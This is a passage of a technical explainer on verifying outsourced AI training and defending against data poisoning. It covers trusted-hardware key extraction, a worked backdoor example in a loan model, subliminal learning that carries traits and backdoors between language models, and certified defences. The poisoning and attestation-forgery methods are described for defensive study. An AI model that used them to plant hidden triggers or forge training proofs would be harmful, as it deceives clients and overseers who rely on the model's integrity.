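Protected processors were of limited use for large models until GPUs had similar features, which Nvidia introduced in its data-centre GPUs with the H100. The GPU exchanges encrypted data with a protected environment on the main processor. In a 2024 benchmark of language models running on an H100, Zhu and colleagues found that these protections slowed most requests by less than 7%, with the slowdown coming mainly from the encrypted transfers. The figure does not apply to large training runs, in which many GPUs constantly exchange gradients.

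Another design runs the training on ordinary GPUs and uses trusted hardware only for checking. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, the provider commits to the numbers that pass between blocks of the model during fine-tuning, and a protected environment later recalculates a sample of the blocks. Xia and colleagues report that this adds 11% to 36% to the training time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the provider has to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples, or about 9 to 15 terabytes for 100,000 examples. The system of Ge and colleagues divides the work similarly.

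Running the whole job inside protected GPUs avoids the weakness of checking only a sample, but it needs newer hardware.

### When the provider owns the machine

Verification with trusted hardware depends on keeping the hardware's signing keys secret. Su and colleagues note that the hardware's guarantees depend on isolation, attestation and assumptions about side channels, which are indirect sources of information about a calculation, such as its timing or pattern of memory use. They cite recent research in which AI workloads remained exposed to attacks through the processor's internal design or the host machine. An attack that reveals only the training data is a privacy problem, but one that reveals a signing key is worse for verification because the attacker can then sign false statements.

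In autumn 2025, several groups showed that someone with physical access could do this cheaply. TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, used a device that cost less than $1,000 to build and was placed between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the memory, but it always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same result. The researchers recovered signing keys from up-to-date Intel systems by watching for repetitions. They could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the main processor being secure. Battering RAM, by researchers in Leuven and Birmingham, attacked an older type of memory with a device that cost about $50.

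Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers or a careless administrator but trusts the company that runs the data centre. In outsourced training, however, the suspect may be the provider that owns the machine, which can open the case, attach a device and take as long as it needs. A $1,000 device would not deter a provider that expected to make $1 million from a backdoor in the bank's loan model.

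A provider that extracted the key could train on unprotected machines and sign a statement that the job had run inside a protected one. The client could not tell that the provider had extracted the key, because a forged statement looks the same as a genuine one.

Trusted hardware is more convincing if a company other than the provider holds the machine. A small provider might rent protected GPUs from a large cloud company and have no physical access to them. The cloud company would have to confirm that the chip that signed the statement is in its building, because a key extracted from a chip elsewhere would also produce valid signatures. The client then relies on the cloud company not to help the provider cheat.

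### Choosing between them

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | Roughly 1,000 times the training itself for language models | 11% to 36% when checking samples |
| Model size in tests | Added weights on models of up to 13 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters, checked by samples |
| Privacy | Hides data and weights from the verifier | Can also hide data from the provider |
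| Whom or what to trust | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | The chip maker, the program inside and anyone with physical access |

A cryptographic proof protects a client much better than trusted hardware does when the client fears a deliberate backdoor and the provider owns the machines. Proving takes too much computation to be practical for training a large model from scratch, but many outsourced jobs are short. At the speed Akgül and colleagues report for rank 8, proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would take less than five hours. Trusted hardware is more practical for long runs, and for clients mainly worried that the provider might read their data or skip some of the work.

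## Honest training on poisoned data

Suppose the bank buys 300 past loan applications from a data broker who invented them. Each shows an applicant with poor finances, a loan amount ending in 37 and the label "approve". The bank adds these rows to its own data, publishes a hash of the whole set and chooses the seed. The provider then trains the model exactly as agreed. A full replay matches to the last bit, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run is valid. But the model approves people who ask for amounts ending in 37.

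In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), Berghoff, who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, proposed an early training record based on a hash tree. He warned that checking such a record guarantees only that the provider used the data it declared. Someone still has to look for poison in the data. He thought doing this entirely by hand was usually unrealistic, and that the automatic detectors of the time were unreliable against sophisticated attacks.

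### What a proof about the data can establish

Sun and Zhang appear to contradict this. They say that their protocol, PoT, lets a model's owner prove that the training data are free from poisoning attacks. But the part of the protocol that deals with poison is a zero-knowledge wrapper around ordinary statistical tests and data-cleaning methods. The statement it proves has the form

running test T on the committed data gives result R.

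Suppose T looks for applicants whose income or debts are far outside the usual range. The broker's 300 applicants are poor but plausible, so the data pass the test, and the proof that they passed is valid. A test that compared approval rates for every pair of final digits would probably expose the 37s, but whoever chose the test would have to suspect that kind of trigger. The proof stops the owner from lying about the result, but it doesn't make the test harder to fool.

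PoT can also prove whether a particular example is in the training data. A writer could use this to check whether a developer trained on a particular text. Against poison, it helps only if somebody has already identified the poisoned example, and it detects only exact copies because the proof compares hashes. Sun and Zhang tested these membership proofs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and found no image for which the owner could lie about membership. They reported no experiment on detecting poison.

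### Provenance records

A commitment to the data is still useful because, together with a process check, it rules out undeclared examples. The client then knows that any poisoned examples must be in the declared files.

A provenance record adds where each example came from, when it arrived and who has handled it since. Berghoff suggested extending the hashes back through the selection and cleaning of the data to the sensor that recorded it, so that nobody could insert samples unnoticed along the way. This does not help when the source itself is dishonest, as with the broker, whose rows would have an accurate record of where they came from.

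The record becomes more useful once someone discovers the fraud, because the bank can then use it to find all 300 rows, every other row from the same broker, and every model trained on them.

Removing their influence is harder. In principle, the bank could go back to the last checkpoint before the first poisoned row and continue training without the broker's data. But if the 300 rows are scattered at random among 100,000, the first will be around row 332 on average, so the bank would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

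SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, reduces the amount of retraining needed. The client divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. If the bank had used 20 shards and put all of the broker's rows in one, it would need to retrain only one of the 20 models. But models trained on fragments of the data may perform worse, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025).

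### Why reading the data can fail

A careful reader of the bank's data might notice the 37s. But some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would find suspicious.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output is unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. When the animal was a wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to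 50.4% in the best case with the model's usual settings.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A teacher with a preference for wolves generates slightly different numbers than it would without one. Training the student to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, which can also change its answers about animals.

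A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which a backdoor passed from one model to another in this way. A client that buys synthetic training data, or receives it from the provider, could therefore read every line without detecting the backdoor.

Researchers disagree about how easily the effect occurs. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It varied with the rank of the LoRA fine-tuning and was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When they trained the wolf student with the model's usual system prompt but tested it without that prompt, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

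Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights of a much smaller model, with 160 million parameters. They also found it between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary.

Using the same model as teacher and student makes a large difference when the student learns from numbers. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student, and among these the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% of students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical increase was only 0.8 points.

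But this advantage was not consistent when the student learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models, so it is unclear how well a dangerous behaviour would transfer.

Filtering may not solve the problem. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related form of poisoning that works across model families and survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), existing ways to prevent subliminal learning require the defender to know which trait to expect.

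A provenance record can help by identifying the model that generated each synthetic example. The client could then avoid data from models related to its own or from models it has no reason to trust.

### Partition and vote

If nobody can be sure of finding the poison, the client can try to limit what a given amount of it could do. Certified robustness to poisoning guarantees that a single answer from the model would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a stated number of training examples in any way. This works without knowing which examples are poisoned or what the trigger looks like.

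In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) get this guarantee by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a vote. A hash of each example determines its part. The hash must depend only on the example, since otherwise one added example could move many others into different parts.

Suppose the bank trains 1,000 models, and they vote 620 to 380 to refuse an application. A poisoned row can affect only the model trained on its part of the data, so it can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the winning side and gives one to the other, which narrows the gap by two. The guarantee therefore covers

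(620 − 380) ÷ 2 = 120 added or removed rows.

Exactly 120 changed votes produce a tie at 500 each, so the guarantee covers 120 added or removed rows if ties go to "refuse" and 119 if they go to "approve". It covers only about 60 altered rows, because altering a row counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different part.

The guarantee also covers removing rows, so it is useful to a bank whose data may already be poisoned. If the models approve an application ending in 37 by 620 to 380, the bank knows that removing any 120 rows would not have changed the decision. If they approve it by 510 to 490, ten poisoned rows could be responsible, and the bank can have a person review the application without knowing that 37 is the trigger.

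*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against triggers only if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. If even a clean model misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it, the vote will be wrong too.

The method loses accuracy because each model learns from a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples at which the method could still certify a correct answer for half of the test images.

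| Task | Training images | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Poison certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The digit results are impressive given that, with 3,000 models, each one saw about 20 images and was right only half the time on its own. For photographs, which are harder to learn to classify from few examples, going from 50 models to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee.

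The method does much better if the client trusts the images and worries only about false labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against 392 false labels, with an accuracy of 89.0%. The bank could not rely on this version because the broker invented whole applications.

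### Following the range of possible weights

Abstract Gradient Training, the method of Sosnin and colleagues, needs only one model. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every weight, and the weights stay within those limits whatever the attacker does to the allowed number of examples.

Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the software limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the attacker may replace one example. The replacement can change the average gradient by at most 2/100, or 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight after the first step is within 0.002 of its value in a clean run. The second step starts from a range of weights instead of a single value, so the gradients of the clean examples become ranges too, and the range of possible weights usually widens. If every set of weights within the final ranges would lead to the refusal of a given application, the refusal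 is certified.

This typically less than doubles the training time. But the limits can become far too wide, partly because the calculation assumes the attacker can do the most damage to every weight at once, which no single poisoned example could do. Sosnin and colleagues measured this on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which might have a false label. The simple ranges had a total width of 340 and took two seconds to compute. An exact calculation for each weight reduced the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

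In their largest tests, the researchers trained only the last layers of networks they had already trained on other data. One network learned to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a rare class of disease. Certified accuracy is the share of scans that the network was guaranteed to classify correctly despite the poison. It stayed above the level the network had reached before this extra training until at least 600 labels per batch were false.

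The method was much weaker against backdoors, where the attacker can also change the input later. Even with no poison, letting the attacker change each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

Voting also gave stronger guarantees against false labels on handwritten digits, but it needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours, whereas Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

### Exact certificates for very small models

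Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the looseness altogether. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some variables are whole numbers, such as 1 for each example the attacker changes and 0 for the others. A general-purpose solver then searches for the choices that do the most damage. If it finishes, it has found the worst possible attack and proved that no other attack does more damage.

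The difficulty is getting the solver to finish. The experiments used only models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour only when the attacker could change fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid but inexact limit on the damage. Earlier methods based on ranges guaranteed nothing on these tasks because their limits were too wide with so little data.

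### Random samples and added noise

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) presents the most recent method, which again uses voting. Each model trains on a small random sample of the data, with random noise added to the examples. The researchers then use an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to calculate how much the attacker could have changed the distribution of these noisy samples.

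Suppose 2% of the data is poisoned and each model is trained on a random sample of 20 examples. The chance that a sample contains no poison is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the poison can affect the votes of at most about 33% of the models. If the vote is 90% to 10%, the attacker could at worst turn it into 57% to 43%, which would not change the majority answer.

Noise improves this limit when the attacker can change each example only slightly. A poisoned example with noise added then looks much like the original with noise added, so a model that sees it may well vote as before. For one common measure, the limit is

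sum over s of P(a sample contains s poisoned examples) × δ(s),

where δ(s) is the greatest difference that s poisoned examples can make after the noise. Without noise, δ(s) is 1 for any s above zero, which gives the 33%. If the noise has a standard deviation twice as large as the biggest change the attacker can make, δ(1) is about 0.20 and the total falls to about 7%. Noise also makes the models less accurate, however, so more of it is not always better.

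Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In one test, the models had to distinguish 1s from 7s, and the attacker could slightly alter 2% of the training images (about 260 of 13,007) as well as the image being classified. Rose and Oprea could certify correct answers for over 45% of the test images. An earlier method that added noise but trained on all the data could not certify any answers when more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned. These guarantees cover only triggers that make small changes to an image, so they would not cover a large sticker.

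None of the four methods was tested on a language model. Splitting a language model's training data among 1,000 models would leave each with too little to learn from, unless the client had an enormous amount of text. The guarantees are also small compared with known attacks. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, which could change up to 250 votes, while a margin of 620 to 380 can withstand only 120 changed votes.

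### When the provider trains the voters

All these certificates are valid only if the training followed the algorithm. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues explicitly assume that the initial weights and the order of the data are fixed, and that the attacker can change only the data. A dishonest provider can also change the initial weights, the order of the data and the algorithm itself.

Suppose the provider ignores the partition and trains all 1,000 models on the poisoned rows. They may then vote 1,000 to 0 to approve an application ending in 37. The formula would certify this decision against 500 poisoned rows, the most it can certify, even though poisoned rows caused the decision.

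A process check can supply the missing assumption. The verifier has to confirm that the hash rule assigned each row to its part and that each model was trained only on its own part. Levine and Feizi's method makes this fairly easy because it already requires training to be repeatable. The software sorts the examples in each part before training and uses the part's number as the random seed, so the provider can't choose the order or the random numbers.

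Voting also makes spot checks more effective. In a single run, a cheating provider can tamper with only a few steps, which a small sample will usually miss. With 1,000 separate models and an honest vote of 620 to 380, the provider has to corrupt about 120 models to change the answer. If the provider commits to all the models first and the verifier then retrains 25 at random, the chance of missing every corrupted one is about 4%.

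The verifier can also combine the two kinds of protection. If it retrains 50 of the 1,000 models and they all match, it can be 95% confident that the provider corrupted fewer than 57. A corrupted model can change one vote, just as a poisoned row can, so subtracting 57 from 120 leaves protection against about 60 poisoned rows. A decision with a narrow margin would have no protection left.

Abstract Gradient Training and the exact method each produce a single model, so one unnoticed edit to its weights would invalidate the guarantee. To rule out such an edit, the client would need a full replay or a cryptographic proof of the whole run. A full replay would take little compute for models as small as those in the experiments.

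As of December 2026, no published system seems to combine a poisoning certificate with a check on the training. *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, lists the two as separate kinds of assurance. The closest work appears to be *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which considers zero-knowledge proofs of training alongside certificates for cases where the provider may be dishonest. But its certificates concern how well a model will perform on new data and do not bound the effect of poisoning.

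### Official guidance and the law

In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, it treats poisoned data as one of three main risks, along with the data supply chain and data that gradually go out of date. ExecutiveGov reports that the recommended steps include verifying the source of data during collection and running quality controls. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

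Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would probably qualify. The article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components. It does not specify a method or how much poisoning a model must withstand.
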